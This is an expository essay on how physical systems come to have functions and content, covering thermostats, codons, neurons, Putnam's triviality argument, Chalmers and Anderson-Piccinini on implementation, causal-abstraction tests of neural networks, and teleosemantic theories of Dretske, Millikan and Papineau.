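# How physical systems come to carry functions and content

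## What is being asked about matter, function and content

Some physical things have functions, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Some also stand for other things, as a cross on a map stands for a church. Both are made of ordinary matter and obey ordinary physical laws, but a complete list of their atoms would not include the heart's function or the cross's meaning. Philosophers of biology and of mind try to explain where functions and meanings come from. Biologists and neuroscientists face the same problem whenever they speak of codes, signals and representations.

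Much of the discussion depends on separating vehicle, content, substrate and function. Theorists commonly distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, as Bechtel notes in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*. The vehicle is the physical state or event that carries the content, and the content is what that state or event is about. A sentence has the same content whether it is spoken or written, but its vehicle differs. The substrate, which is the material a system is made of, is distinct from both. Function is distinct too, since many things, such as doorstops, have a function but are not about anything.

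### A strip, a codon and a neuron

Many household thermostats use a strip of two metals, typically brass and steel, joined face to face. Brass expands by about 19 parts per million for each degree Celsius of warming and steel by about 13, according to Nave's *Bimetallic Strips*. Because the metals cannot slide past each other, the strip curves as it warms. UC Santa Barbara's *Bimetallic strip* describes the usual arrangement in a thermostat, a spiral strip with one end connected to the temperature setting and the other near a contact for the furnace. When the room cools enough, the moving end closes the circuit and the furnace starts. The vehicle is the curvature of the strip. Its function is to switch the furnace on and off. Its content, if it has any, is something like the temperature of the room, though an engineer could describe every step without calling the curvature a sign of anything.

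A codon is a run of three nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA. Four letters in three places give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 codons. NHGRI's *Codon*, a glossary page from the US genome research institute, lists 61 that specify amino acids (the units of a protein) and 3 that signal the end of protein synthesis. In DNA, the triplet GCT corresponds to the amino acid alanine. The triplet is the vehicle, and its function is to determine which amino acid the cell adds next. Its content may be "add alanine here", which would make it an instruction that can go unfulfilled but can't be false in the way a report can.

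Biologists talk as if genes had content. Artiga (2024), in *Biological Information*, lists translation, transcription, proofreading and the genetic program among the standard terms of molecular biology. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *On genetic information and genetic coding* describes how the idea that genes have semantic properties, as well as ordinary causal ones, spread into the textbooks. Philosophers still disagree about whether "proofreading" literally describes what an enzyme does or is just a handy comparison with an editor, and the popularity of the vocabulary does little to settle the question.

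The neuron is the most tempting case for attributing content. In the visual cortex of mammals, some cells fire rapidly when an edge at a certain angle moves across a small patch of the visual field, and fire much less at other times. The vehicle is the burst of electrical pulses. Its job is harder to state than the thermostat's, because the burst affects other neurons and, through them, what the animal sees and where it turns. The content would be roughly that an edge is moving in that patch. This is plausible partly because the signal can apparently be wrong. An experimenter can make the cell fire by passing a small current into it when no edge is in view, and it's then natural to describe the cell as signalling an edge that does not exist, which philosophers call misrepresentation. A mere effect can't misrepresent its cause, even when the cause is unusual, as when smoke comes from a stage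 machine instead of a fire.

### Three questions

*What makes this state carry this function or content?* The strip in the thermostat bends, conducts electricity, and adds a few grams to the fitting on the wall. Only one of its effects is its function, and something must determine which. The same problem arises with the causes of the neuron's firing. The edge causes the firing through a chain that includes the pattern of light on the retina and the activity of the cells just before the neuron in the pathway. If the firing is about the edge, something must make it about the edge rather than another cause in that chain.

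*Why does this kind of activity suit it?* This question is easy to confuse with the question of what confers the function. An example from Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) helps separate them. He suggests that if someone regularly uses a block of wood to hold a door open, then holding the door open is the block's function. The block is a doorstop because of how it is used, but how good a doorstop it is depends on its weight and friction. "Fit" is a convenient word for whatever answers either question.

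A strip of two metals suits a thermostat because the metals expand at different rates, so a small change in temperature bends the strip enough to work a switch. A strip of one metal would lengthen slightly and hardly curl. Counting only partly explains why codons suit their function. Pairs of letters would give only 16 combinations, too few for the 20 standard amino acids, so three is the shortest uniform length that works. But counting does not explain why GCT goes with alanine in particular, a question that experiments with the genetic code bear on. It is less obvious why bursts of pulses should suit edges, and even less obvious why the unpleasantness of pain should suit protecting the body.

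*Is a missing explanation of feeling different in kind from ordinary ignorance?* Biologists have good evidence that zebra stripes deter biting flies but, as the philosopher Justin Garson mentions, they do not fully understand why the flies avoid striped surfaces. This is ordinary ignorance, and more work on flies will presumably remove it. Some philosophers think feeling is different, and that a person could know every physical fact about a brain and still find it unintelligible that the brain's activity feels like anything. They call this an explanatory gap.

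In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, the vitalists held that physics could never explain how living things are organized towards goals, so they added "vital forces" to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces the view into the twentieth century, by which time it had largely fallen out of favour. This is a reason for caution here, because it shows that people have mistaken an ordinary gap in explanation for a special one before. But one precedent can't show that every gap that looks special will close.

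### Pumping and thumping

"Function" has at least two meanings in this literature, and the standard example for telling them apart is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a sound.

Cummins defended what philosophers now call causal-role function, which is what a part contributes to what the whole system can do. Suppose a system *s* has some capacity, such as an animal's capacity to carry oxygen to its tissues, and *A* correctly explains it by breaking it down into simpler capacities of parts that work together in an organized way. Then, roughly, a part *x* has the function of doing φ, relative to *A*, if *x* can do φ in *s* and *A* relies on that fact. The usual explanation of circulation relies on the heart's ability to pump but not on its thumping, so only pumping counts as its function relative to that explanation.

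Because functions are relative to *A*, Cummins accepts that if a psychologist explained some mental capacity by appeal to the heart's regular thump, it would be proper to say that the heart functions as a noise-maker. He also considers an analysis in which every part of the circulatory system makes its own noise, the noises add up to a general circulatory noise, and the heart supplies the throb. This would seem to give the heart the function of throbbing audibly. Cummins answers that an analysis is worthwhile to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in type, and that the organization joining them is complex. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly on all three counts. But he concedes that this is a matter of degree with no sharp line, so on his account nature alone does not determine which functions there are.

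A part's selected function is the effect for which evolution, learning or design kept it. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* defends the evolutionary version, on which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Pumping is a function of the heart on this view because it helped the owners of earlier hearts survive and reproduce, which is part of why hearts exist today. This does not require that the original mutations occurred in order to produce a pump, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) explains that they did not. Earlier hearts also thumped, but thumping is not a function of the heart because it did not help their owners survive or reproduce.

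Cummins had objected in advance to this style of explanation. He wrote that what hearts do is causally irrelevant to why vertebrates have them; citing it as the explanation is like explaining a building's height by the length of its shadow. Defenders of selected function reply that the relevant effects lie in the past. A heart's pumping did not cause that heart to exist, but the pumping of its predecessors helped to. This seems a good reply as far as it goes, since it requires neither backward causation nor a designer.

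Both definitions choose pumping over thumping, but they differ in how they treat defective organs. Suppose a baby is born with a hole in the wall between the chambers of the heart, and the heart cannot circulate enough blood to sustain life. On Cummins's account, this heart lacks the function of circulating blood adequately, because a part must be able to do whatever its function is. On the selected account, the heart has that function but fails to perform it. Garson explains that a trait's history determines which function it has, while its present condition determines whether it can perform that function. Conversely, an organ that appeared yesterday by chance, with no ancestors, and pumped well would have a causal-role function but no selected one.

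Many philosophers keep both notions, using causal-role function to explain how a part contributes to the whole and selected function to explain why the part is there. The difference matters for content because a state with content can be in error. A standard that a state can fail to meet seems useful in any account of misrepresentation. Selected function provides one, but causal-role function, at least in Cummins's version, does not. The thermostat's strip gets its selected function from an engineer's choice, and the codon's role has a long evolutionary history. Garson would add a further source for the neuron. Neurons do not have offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do, and he holds that this can also give them new functions within a single lifetime.

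### Roles, contents and feelings

The semantic content of a state is what it is about, or what it represents as true, in a way that can make the state correct or incorrect. The phenomenal character of a state is what it feels like to be in it. A kidney has a function but, as far as anyone knows, no semantic content or phenomenal character. The belief that Paris is in France has content but perhaps no particular feel. A pain in the foot has a feel and may also have content (that something is wrong with the foot).

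The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism, an influential theory of mental states, as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in a cognitive system, whatever its internal constitution. The role consists of causal relations to sensory input, other mental states and behaviour. In a deliberately crude version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for it to stop, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. The "function" in functionalism is a causal role, regardless of how the state came to have it.

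It follows that different materials could play the same role. If one kind of neural activity plays the pain role in humans and some silicon-based state plays it in a hypothetical Martian, then both humans and the Martian can be in pain. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Functionalism allows it, whereas the identity theory holds that each type of mental state is a particular type of neural state, which seems to imply that a creature with a very different brain can't be in pain. The heart is a more familiar example of multiple realizability, since surgeons have used artificial pumps to keep blood circulating.

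Two systems can produce the same output without being alike in the relevant way. Cummins observes that a person and a machine might solve a problem for substantially the same reason, because the organization of simple steps explains most of the result and the physical details explain little. A bell and a synthesizer can also make similar sounds, but the explanations have little in common. Functionalism is most plausible where organization explains most of what a system does. Whether organization explains feelings to the same extent is one of the main points in dispute.

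### Doing something and meaning something

A complete account of how a system behaves may still leave open whether any of its states mean anything. The thermostat has served as the test case. Daniel Dennett proposed that people can take the "intentional stance" towards it, explaining and predicting its behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives an example of such an explanation: the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be at 65. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett objects that a single kind of causal chain explains everything this description covers, so talk of wanting adds nothing to the account of how the thermostat works.

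Bennett thinks an animal looking for food is different. It seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers all and only those episodes. Saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it food picks out a pattern that physiology would miss. This is a sensible test of when to describe an animal this way, but it doesn't fully answer the question about content, because a description can be useful even when it is unclear what makes it true. A physiologist who traced every current in the edge-sensitive neuron could explain why it fired and what happened next without saying that the firing is about an edge. That claim may follow from the physiology together with the animal's history, it may depend on something else, or the question may have no single right answer.

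Computation, function, content and feeling may not all have the same kind of explanation, so it is safer to take them one at a time. A pocket calculator adds 7 and 5. An explanation of why its circuits count as adding may leave open whether the 12 on the display stands for apples or dollars, since the person pressing the keys seems to decide that. A bookkeeper who does the sum in her head knows that it is about dollars, and may be bored while she does it. A theory could correctly explain the adding without explaining what makes the sum about dollars, or explain both without explaining how she can feel bored.

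## When a physical process counts as a computation

A pocket calculator adds using gates, small circuits whose output voltage depends on their input voltages. Even a single gate shows why it is hard to say when a physical process counts as a computation.

In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel shows that one circuit can compute two different logical functions, depending on how people label its voltages. The example is a gate with two inputs and one output, each of which settles at about 0 or 5 volts. The output is high (about 5 volts) only when both inputs are high.

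| First input | Second input | Output | With 5 V as 1 | With 5 V as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If 5 volts stands for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the function AND. If it stands for 0, the same voltages give an output of 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR. Engineers now usually let the high voltage stand for 1, but Curtis-Trudel mentions that some early electronic computers did the reverse.

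The gate's physics still rules out at least half of the 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. One row of the gate's table has a different output from the other three, and relabelling can't change that. Swapping the labels on an input only reorders the rows, and swapping them on the output flips every value in the output column. Even someone who labelled each of the three wires separately could get only the 8 functions with a three-to-one split, such as AND, OR and their negations. They couldn't get "exactly one input is 1", because its outputs split two and two.

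As Oron Shagrir has stressed, people can group voltages differently as well as label them differently, and this too leaves open which function a gate computes. Suppose a gate works with three ranges of voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middling in every other case. High always counts as 1 and low as 0. The gate then computes AND if middling voltages count as 0, and OR if they count as 1.

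Shagrir and Mark Sprevak conclude that what the voltages represent helps to determine which function a logic gate computes. Joe Dewhurst thinks the computation is just the processing of the voltages, and that whether we call the gate AND or OR is a matter of convention. Dewhurst's view seems the simpler account of the gate. But to explain why a machine gave the right answer to a logic problem, we also need to know what its voltages represent.

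### Putnam's rock

The simplest theory of implementation, the relation between a physical process and the computation it carries out, is the simple mapping account. It requires a way of grouping a system's detailed physical states into types, and a function *f* that maps each type to a state of the computation. Whenever the system is in a type *p*₁ with *f*(*p*₁) = *m*₁, and the rules of the computation lead from *m*₁ to *m*₂, the system must go into a type *p*₂ with *f*(*p*₂) = *m*₂. The account allows any material, so it suits multiple realizability well, but its weakness is that it also allows almost any grouping of states.

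In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam used this freedom to argue that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. "Without inputs" means that nothing from outside affects the sequence of states.

Take an automaton with two states and the rule that A leads to B and B leads to A. If it starts in A, it can run ABABABA. Now take a rock that lies in the sun for seven minutes. Light, heat and gravity from outside keep changing it, so Putnam assumes that it never returns to exactly the same overall physical state. Call the range of states it passes through in the first minute *s*₁, in the second minute *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇. Then define two larger states:

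A = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇

B = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

The rock is in A during the first minute, B during the second and A again during the third. It makes every transition the automaton requires, and does so because of physical laws, so according to the simple mapping account it has implemented the automaton. The assumption that states do not recur is essential, because a state that occurred in both the first minute and the second would have to count as both A and B.

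The same seven minutes can also be mapped to other automata. For one that runs through the states ABCABCA, let A be *s*₁ or *s*₄ or *s*₇, let B be *s*₂ or *s*₅, and let C be *s*₃ or *s*₆. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, points out that Putnam keeps the region of space and time fixed and varies only how he divides it. John Searle, who holds that computation depends on an observer, similarly claimed that the molecules in his wall could be running the WordStar program.

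If this is right, some ordinary explanations in computer science fail. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a laptop that sorts a list slowly because it uses selection sort, which takes a number of steps proportional to *n*² for a list of *n* items. Mergesort takes a number proportional to *n* log *n*. For 1,000 items, that is roughly ten thousand steps instead of a million. But if the laptop implements every sorting algorithm at once, it also implements mergesort, so the fact that it uses selection sort can't explain why it is slow.

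If a computation underlies human thought, then by Putnam's reasoning some mapping also connects it to a bucket of water. Schweizer notes that this makes the bucket a mind only if implementing the right computation is enough to make something a mind, an assumption Chalmers calls the computational sufficiency thesis. Schweizer would give up that thesis and keep the simple mapping account. He thinks a mind also needs capacities such as using language and planning, and the bucket shows none of them, so a theory of cognition has nothing to explain about it. This protects a computational science of the mind but gives computation a smaller role in it.

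### What the rock would have done

David Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) starts from the fact that Putnam's mapping covers only one stretch of actual history, while an automaton's rule also covers what would happen in other circumstances. If a cloud had cooled the rock in the third minute, the rock would have gone into a state on neither of Putnam's lists, but under the automaton's rule, B would still lead to A.

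Chalmers showed that this requirement is still too easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. We can count the clock's successive states as A, B, A and so on when the dial is at 1, and as B, A, B and so on when it is at 2. Then if the system had started in B, it would have gone to A, whatever happened around it. Chalmers accepts that any system with a clock and a dial implements every finite automaton without inputs.

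A computation with inputs is harder to implement, because the system must respond correctly to every possible series of inputs, including those it never receives. With one binary input at each of seven steps, there are 2⁷ = 128 such series. But a system that keeps a record of its inputs can still qualify, because the label given to its physical state can depend on the whole record. Requiring the right outputs excludes many systems, but not those that produce those outputs through a quite different process.

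Chalmers thought the problem was that the automata's states have no internal structure, so he replaced them with combinatorial state automata. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes these as essentially automata whose states are vectors, or lists of values. To implement one, a physical system must divide into parts that correspond to the items on the list, and the causal relations among the parts must match the automaton's rules.

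A three-digit binary counter shows how a combinatorial automaton differs from an ordinary one. As an ordinary automaton, the counter has eight states in a fixed order, which a clock can also run through. The combinatorial description divides it into three parts and gives a rule for each. Counting from the right, the third digit flips only when the first two are both 1, so changing the second digit must sometimes change what the third digit does next. A clock doesn't need parts that affect one another in this way. The requirements also grow quickly with the number of parts. An automaton with 20 binary parts has 1,048,576 combined states, and its rules must hold for all of them.

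Chalmers's reply allows rocks to implement some very simple computations and one system to implement several at once. He accepts both results, provided that rocks do not implement the complex computations that might matter for having a mind. His account does not settle whether a gate computes AND or OR, because the gate's causal structure is the same under both labellings. It also needs some limit on what can count as a part. If parts can be as artificial as Putnam's states, requiring several of them may not help much.

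### How much the states reveal

Other philosophers have tried to restrict the grouping itself. Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, summarize the robust mapping account that they defended in a 2024 book. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, a review of the book, sets out its four criteria:

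- **S:** At least some of the system's physical states or forces map onto the inputs, states or outputs of the computation, and the system's lawful dynamics generate the computation's dynamics.
- **P:** Every transition in the computation corresponds to one or more lawful physical changes.
- **Physical-computational equivalence:** The physical states carry the same amount of information about the course of the computation as the computational states they map onto.
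- **U:** An agent could use the system for the computation.

A description that meets only S and P is weak. One that also meets the equivalence criterion is robust, and one that meets all four criteria is strong. A system counts as computing if it has a robust description.

Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini consider an argument for universal implementation inspired by Chalmers's discussion of finite automata. They reply that its mapping satisfies S and P but violates the equivalence criterion. The rock's run of ABABABA shows how this can happen. Someone who learns only that the automaton is in state A can't tell whether it is at the first, third, fifth or seventh step, but learning that the rock is in *s*₃ tells them it is at the third. If the four steps are equally likely, *s*₃ carries two more bits of information about the run than A does. Putnam's labelling therefore groups together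 physical states that carry very different information about which step the run has reached. In an ordinary gate, by contrast, outputs of 4.9 and 5.1 volts both show that the two inputs were high, and the difference between them is normally just noise.

The criterion also helps with the gate that has three ranges of voltage. If middling voltages count as 0, a low output shows that both inputs were 0, but its label, 0, leaves three combinations of inputs open. The physical state carries more information than the label, so this grouping fails, and the grouping that gives OR fails for a similar reason. The criterion leaves a computation with three values. This supports Anderson and Piccinini's claim that their criterion removes the arbitrary groupings on which arguments for indeterminacy rely. However, the criterion does not settle whether the two-voltage gate computes AND or OR, because swapping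 the two labels leaves the information unchanged. That may not be a problem if Dewhurst is right that the difference there is conventional.

Miłkowski (2024), in *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, points out that a mechanism too large for any conceivable agent to manage would fail the usability criterion. Anderson and Piccinini agree in their reply, but say that such a mechanism could still compute, because only strong descriptions require usability. They add that a usable system must do all the computing itself, leaving none of it to whatever encodes the inputs or reads the outputs. This would be another problem for the rock, since a person would have to work out the automaton's run before writing the rock's labels.

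Miłkowski doubts that someone could rescue a bad mapping by dismissing physical states that don't fit as irrelevant to the computation, because leaving them out could disrupt the match in information. Anderson and Piccinini do allow that some physical details matter to one computation and not to another in the same system. If one computation is embedded in the other and both pass the equivalence test, the system implements both.

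The harder objections concern brains. Anderson and Piccinini promise a single account of artefacts and living things in their book, but Williams (2024), in *It takes two to make a view go right*, argues that they supply two, the robust mapping account for artefacts and Piccinini's older mechanistic account for neurons. The mechanistic account describes a mechanism with some details left out. Williams objects that however many details one omits, the result is still a description of a mechanism and not a formal object such as an automaton, so something must still connect the two. Kersten wonders whether the robust mapping account makes the mechanistic one obsolete, and he wanted more on how cognitive scientists and neuroscientists use computational models. Anderson and Piccinini say that finding the signature of computation in neural systems will take empirical work. Their account therefore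 provides a test that the edge-sensitive neuron might pass, but it does not specify what the neuron computes.

### Counting cards and labelling circuits

Curtis-Trudel thinks Putnam's conclusion may be true and harmless. He borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, who observed that a pile of playing cards has no number until someone says what to count. The same pile is fifty-two cards or one pack, and a person could invent other units, such as half-cards or thirds of cards, to get almost any number. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because the question "how many cards?" has only one correct answer for a given pile.

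On this view, implementation is a relation among three things: a physical system, a computation and a labelling scheme. The scheme groups physical states into types and assigns each type a value. Given the usual scheme for digital circuits, an engineer with a voltmeter can test whether a gate computes AND. A scheme for the visual system would group states by features such as neurons' spike rates. A rock has no spikes, so it computes nothing relative to that scheme. It does compute relative to Putnam's labels, but those labels don't help anyone understand it.

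This is a convincing defence of computer science, since engineers and neuroscientists have good reasons to prefer some labelling schemes to others. It is less helpful to someone who believes that a system has a mind because of what it computes, since whether a person is in pain presumably doesn't depend on which scheme a scientist finds useful. They still need a reason to discount the strange schemes that is independent of anyone's purposes, and Anderson and Piccinini's criterion is one attempt to provide it.

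### Any network, any algorithm

People who study artificial neural networks face a practical version of Putnam's problem. They can record and alter every value inside a network, and they want to know which algorithm it has learned. Many of them use a method based on causal abstraction. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changes to the network have the effects that the corresponding changes to the algorithm would have. If *L* is the network, *H* the algorithm, τ the translation from states of one to states of the other, and ω the translation of the changes, then for every permitted change *i*:

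τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*))

Altering the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the alteration and then running the algorithm.

Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. One possible algorithm compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, a researcher runs it on one set of items and again on another set in which the first pair has changed from matching to not matching. The researcher then copies the internal activity thought to record the first pair's comparison from the second run into the first. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should flip. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

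A network rarely records a comparison in a few particular units, so before making the swap, the researcher applies an alignment map, a reversible function that describes a layer's activity in new coordinates. Geiger and colleagues found that a simple rotation was enough for a network trained on this task. They also describe a small circuit in which one part records whether the first pair match and another already holds the final answer. No part records whether the second pair match. But the two parts have equal values exactly when the second pair match, so a reversible change of variables produces a new variable that records it. Described in these terms, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm, even though it seems to reach the answer in one step.

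Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on the alignment map, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for the task it solves. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
- At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
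- The network is large enough to match its units to the steps of the algorithm in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The proof relies on there being uncountably many real numbers but only countably many inputs. This makes it possible to choose a map under which each coordinate alone identifies the complete state of the layer. Any coordinate can then stand for any step of the algorithm, because it contains everything needed to work out the value of that step. A swap combines coordinates from different runs, usually in a combination that no ordinary run produces. The map can be defined to send each new combination to a pattern of activity that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. There are uncountably many suitable patterns for each answer, so an unused one is always available. As with Putnam's labelling,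 constructing this map requires knowing in advance what the algorithm would do.

A proof that such maps exist does not show that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. On the matching task, the most complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. But for an algorithm that begins by copying the first item, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were not powerful enough.

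Sutter and colleagues also tested the Pythia language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In this task, a model reads a sentence in which, say, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and it must continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested for first determines the order of the names and then picks one. Only the larger models learned the task. But with a sufficiently complex map, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. A model with random weights cannot be using a procedure for identifying who received a mango, so the map must have been supplying most of the algorithm.

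Training did affect how complex the map had to be. The largest model began answering correctly around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate throughout, even before training began, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. This suggests that training adds something to the network that simple maps can capture. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot turn it into a formal argument.

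The theorem does not cover linear maps, because they must apply the same rule to every state. The linear maps in these experiments could do little more than rotate a layer's coordinates. They could not assign each odd combination its own output, as the proof requires. A linear map can therefore fail to align a network with an algorithm, so its success is informative.

It is harder to justify drawing the line at linear maps. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, so a researcher who looked only for linear structure would miss what those networks do. But they knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly. Linearity seems to be a good working assumption about many networks, but it is not part of what implementation means. Sutter and colleagues call this choice a dilemma, because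 restricting the maps risks missing real structure, while allowing complex ones risks finding structure that isn't there.

### How the theorem differs from Putnam's argument

Geiger and colleagues read the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. It is stronger because it meets many of the demands that were meant to block his argument. Putnam's rock has no inputs, goes through one history, and has states without parts. The theorem, by contrast, covers every input in a countable set and what would happen under interventions on separate steps of the algorithm. Requiring counterfactuals and structure, as Chalmers did, therefore doesn't block the argument if the parts can be arbitrary. Chalmers's defenders can reply that a coordinate produced by a very complicated map is not a part of the network in any ordinary sense. That is plausible, but they then need a theory of what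 counts as a part.

In other ways, the theorem is weaker than Putnam's argument. It does not apply to rocks, because it requires a system that preserves information about its inputs and can produce every output. It also assumes that the network already solves the task, so the network's behaviour limits which algorithms it can count as running. A suitable network that sorts lists could count as running either selection sort or mergesort, since both put a list in order, but it could not count as playing chess. Putnam's argument has no such limit, because his automata have no inputs or outputs. The experiments with random weights go beyond the theorem, because those networks can't do the task, but the results only show what particular maps achieved on particular data.

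Both kinds of mapping also do badly on new cases. Putnam's labels cover seven minutes and can't be used to predict what the rock will do in the eighth. Sutter and colleagues' maps had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Geiger and colleagues accept that even unrestricted maps show implementation in a minimal sense, but they think a good explanation should predict what a system will do next. Suppose a child succeeds at the matching task with shapes and faces because she compares each pair and then compares the results. She should also succeed with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. We couldn't predict this from a mapping that merely fitted her past answers.

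This seems the best reason to take some computational descriptions more seriously than others, and it doesn't require deciding in advance to favour linear maps. But it doesn't settle whether the gate is an AND gate or an OR gate. An engineer who calls it an AND gate and one who calls it an OR gate will predict the same voltages, and both will be right. If only one name is correct, the reason probably has to do with what the gate is for.

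## How selection and use give a physical state its function and content

An engineer can say what a gate is for, but no engineer wired the edge-sensitive neuron, so if its firing is about edges, something other than a designer's intention must make it so. Many theories of content start from correlations, such as the neuron's tendency to fire when there is an edge. They have to add something, because a correlation alone doesn't explain why firing when there is no edge would be a mistake.

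### Information as a change in probability

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines correlational information in terms of probability. One thing's being in state *F* carries information about another thing's being in state *G* whenever

P(*G* | *F*) ≠ P(*G*)

*F* carries information about *G* when the probability of *G* given *F* differs from the probability of *G* overall. Suppose an edge is present in a neuron's patch of the visual field 10% of the time, but 80% of the time when the neuron is firing rapidly. Rapid firing then carries information about the edge. A standard measure of how much is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, which here is log₂(0.8/0.1), or 3 bits. If the firing left the probability at 10%, the measure would be log₂ 1, or zero.

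An animal can rely on a correlation only if it will continue to hold. Shea imagines someone who falls ill after eating meat of a certain shade of green, which is a sign of a harmful bacterium. The person then avoids leaves of the same shade. The leaves are also poisonous, but because of a toxin that keeps herbivores away, so the person is right about them only by luck. Shea therefore calls a correlation exploitable only within a region where it holds for a single reason.

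Even the exploitable correlations of a state are too numerous for all of them to be its content. The neuron's firing also carries information about nearer causes than the edge, such as the light on the retina. These nearer causes usually correlate with the firing better than the edge does, so choosing the strongest correlation would not single out the edge. Given the firing, "an edge or a shadow" is also at least as probable as "an edge". Weak correlations can matter too, since an animal may do well to flee from a rustle that only slightly raises the chance of a predator.

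Correlation also leaves no room for error. If there is an edge on 80% of the occasions when the neuron fires, there is none on the other 20%, but those occasions are part of the correlation too, so they don't count as errors. Requiring a perfect correlation makes the problem worse, because every apparent error would widen the belief's content until the belief was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that it is a cat. If a belief is about whatever always causes it, then Joan's belief must be about cats or small foxes, and she has made no mistake.

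### What a state is supposed to indicate

Fred Dretske's solution was to distinguish what a state indicates from what it has the function of indicating. In his strict sense, a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and, given normal background circumstances, the state makes it certain, so nothing can indicate falsely. But a thing can fail to perform its function, as the baby's defective heart did, so a state whose function is to indicate a condition can occur when that condition is absent.

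On Dretske's later view, learning can give a state its function. Suppose a young bird has a brain state that occurs when it sees a ripe berry. Pecking in that state brings food, so the bird learns to peck whenever the state occurs. The state now controls pecking because it indicated berries, and indicating berries becomes its function. If a red bead later triggers the state, the state misrepresents the bead as a ripe berry.

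Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that this account cannot easily provide both a definite content and a realistic possibility of error. If the state must correlate perfectly with berries while the bird is learning, it is clear what the state was recruited to indicate, but the bird can't make mistakes until learning is over. Real animals make mistakes throughout. If a weaker correlation is enough, the bird can make mistakes while learning, but the state will also have correlated to some degree with food, with red things and with small round things. Rewards followed all of these to some extent, so it is unclear which of them the state was recruited to indicate. (The usual example of this problem is a frog that snaps at flies and pellets alike.)

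### Judging a signal by how others use it

Ruth Millikan starts instead with what a signal's users do with it. On her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. Its content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer's response to succeed in the way that explains why such consumers still exist. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger and wasted energy when there wasn't, so the slap means that there is danger here and now.

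This makes content much less dependent on reliability. Suppose nine in ten beaver slaps are false alarms. If a needless dive does little harm and the one needed dive in ten saves a life, every slap still means danger, and the nine given when there is none are false. On Dretske's strict notion of indication, a slap given when there is no danger could not indicate danger.

The honeybee's dance is a more complex case. The angle and length of a bee's waggling run vary with the direction and distance of nectar, and other bees fly in the corresponding direction for the corresponding distance. In Shea's illustration, two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. If someone has removed the nectar, the dance is false. Millikan can give content even to a dance at an angle no bee has used before, such as exactly 42.5 degrees to the vertical,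 because bees evolved to follow a general rule relating angles to directions, not a list of particular dances.

David Papineau first defines a desire's content as the effect for which evolution or learning favoured it. A belief's content is then, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. If a belief makes a hungry man go to the fridge, its content is that there is food in the fridge, because that condition would make the trip succeed. But the trip also depends on his belief about where the fridge is, so Papineau applies the rule to whole sets of beliefs and then compares sets to find what each belief contributes. A harder problem is that even true beliefs don't guarantee success, because it may depend on background conditions about which the man has no beliefs, such as oxygen in the air.

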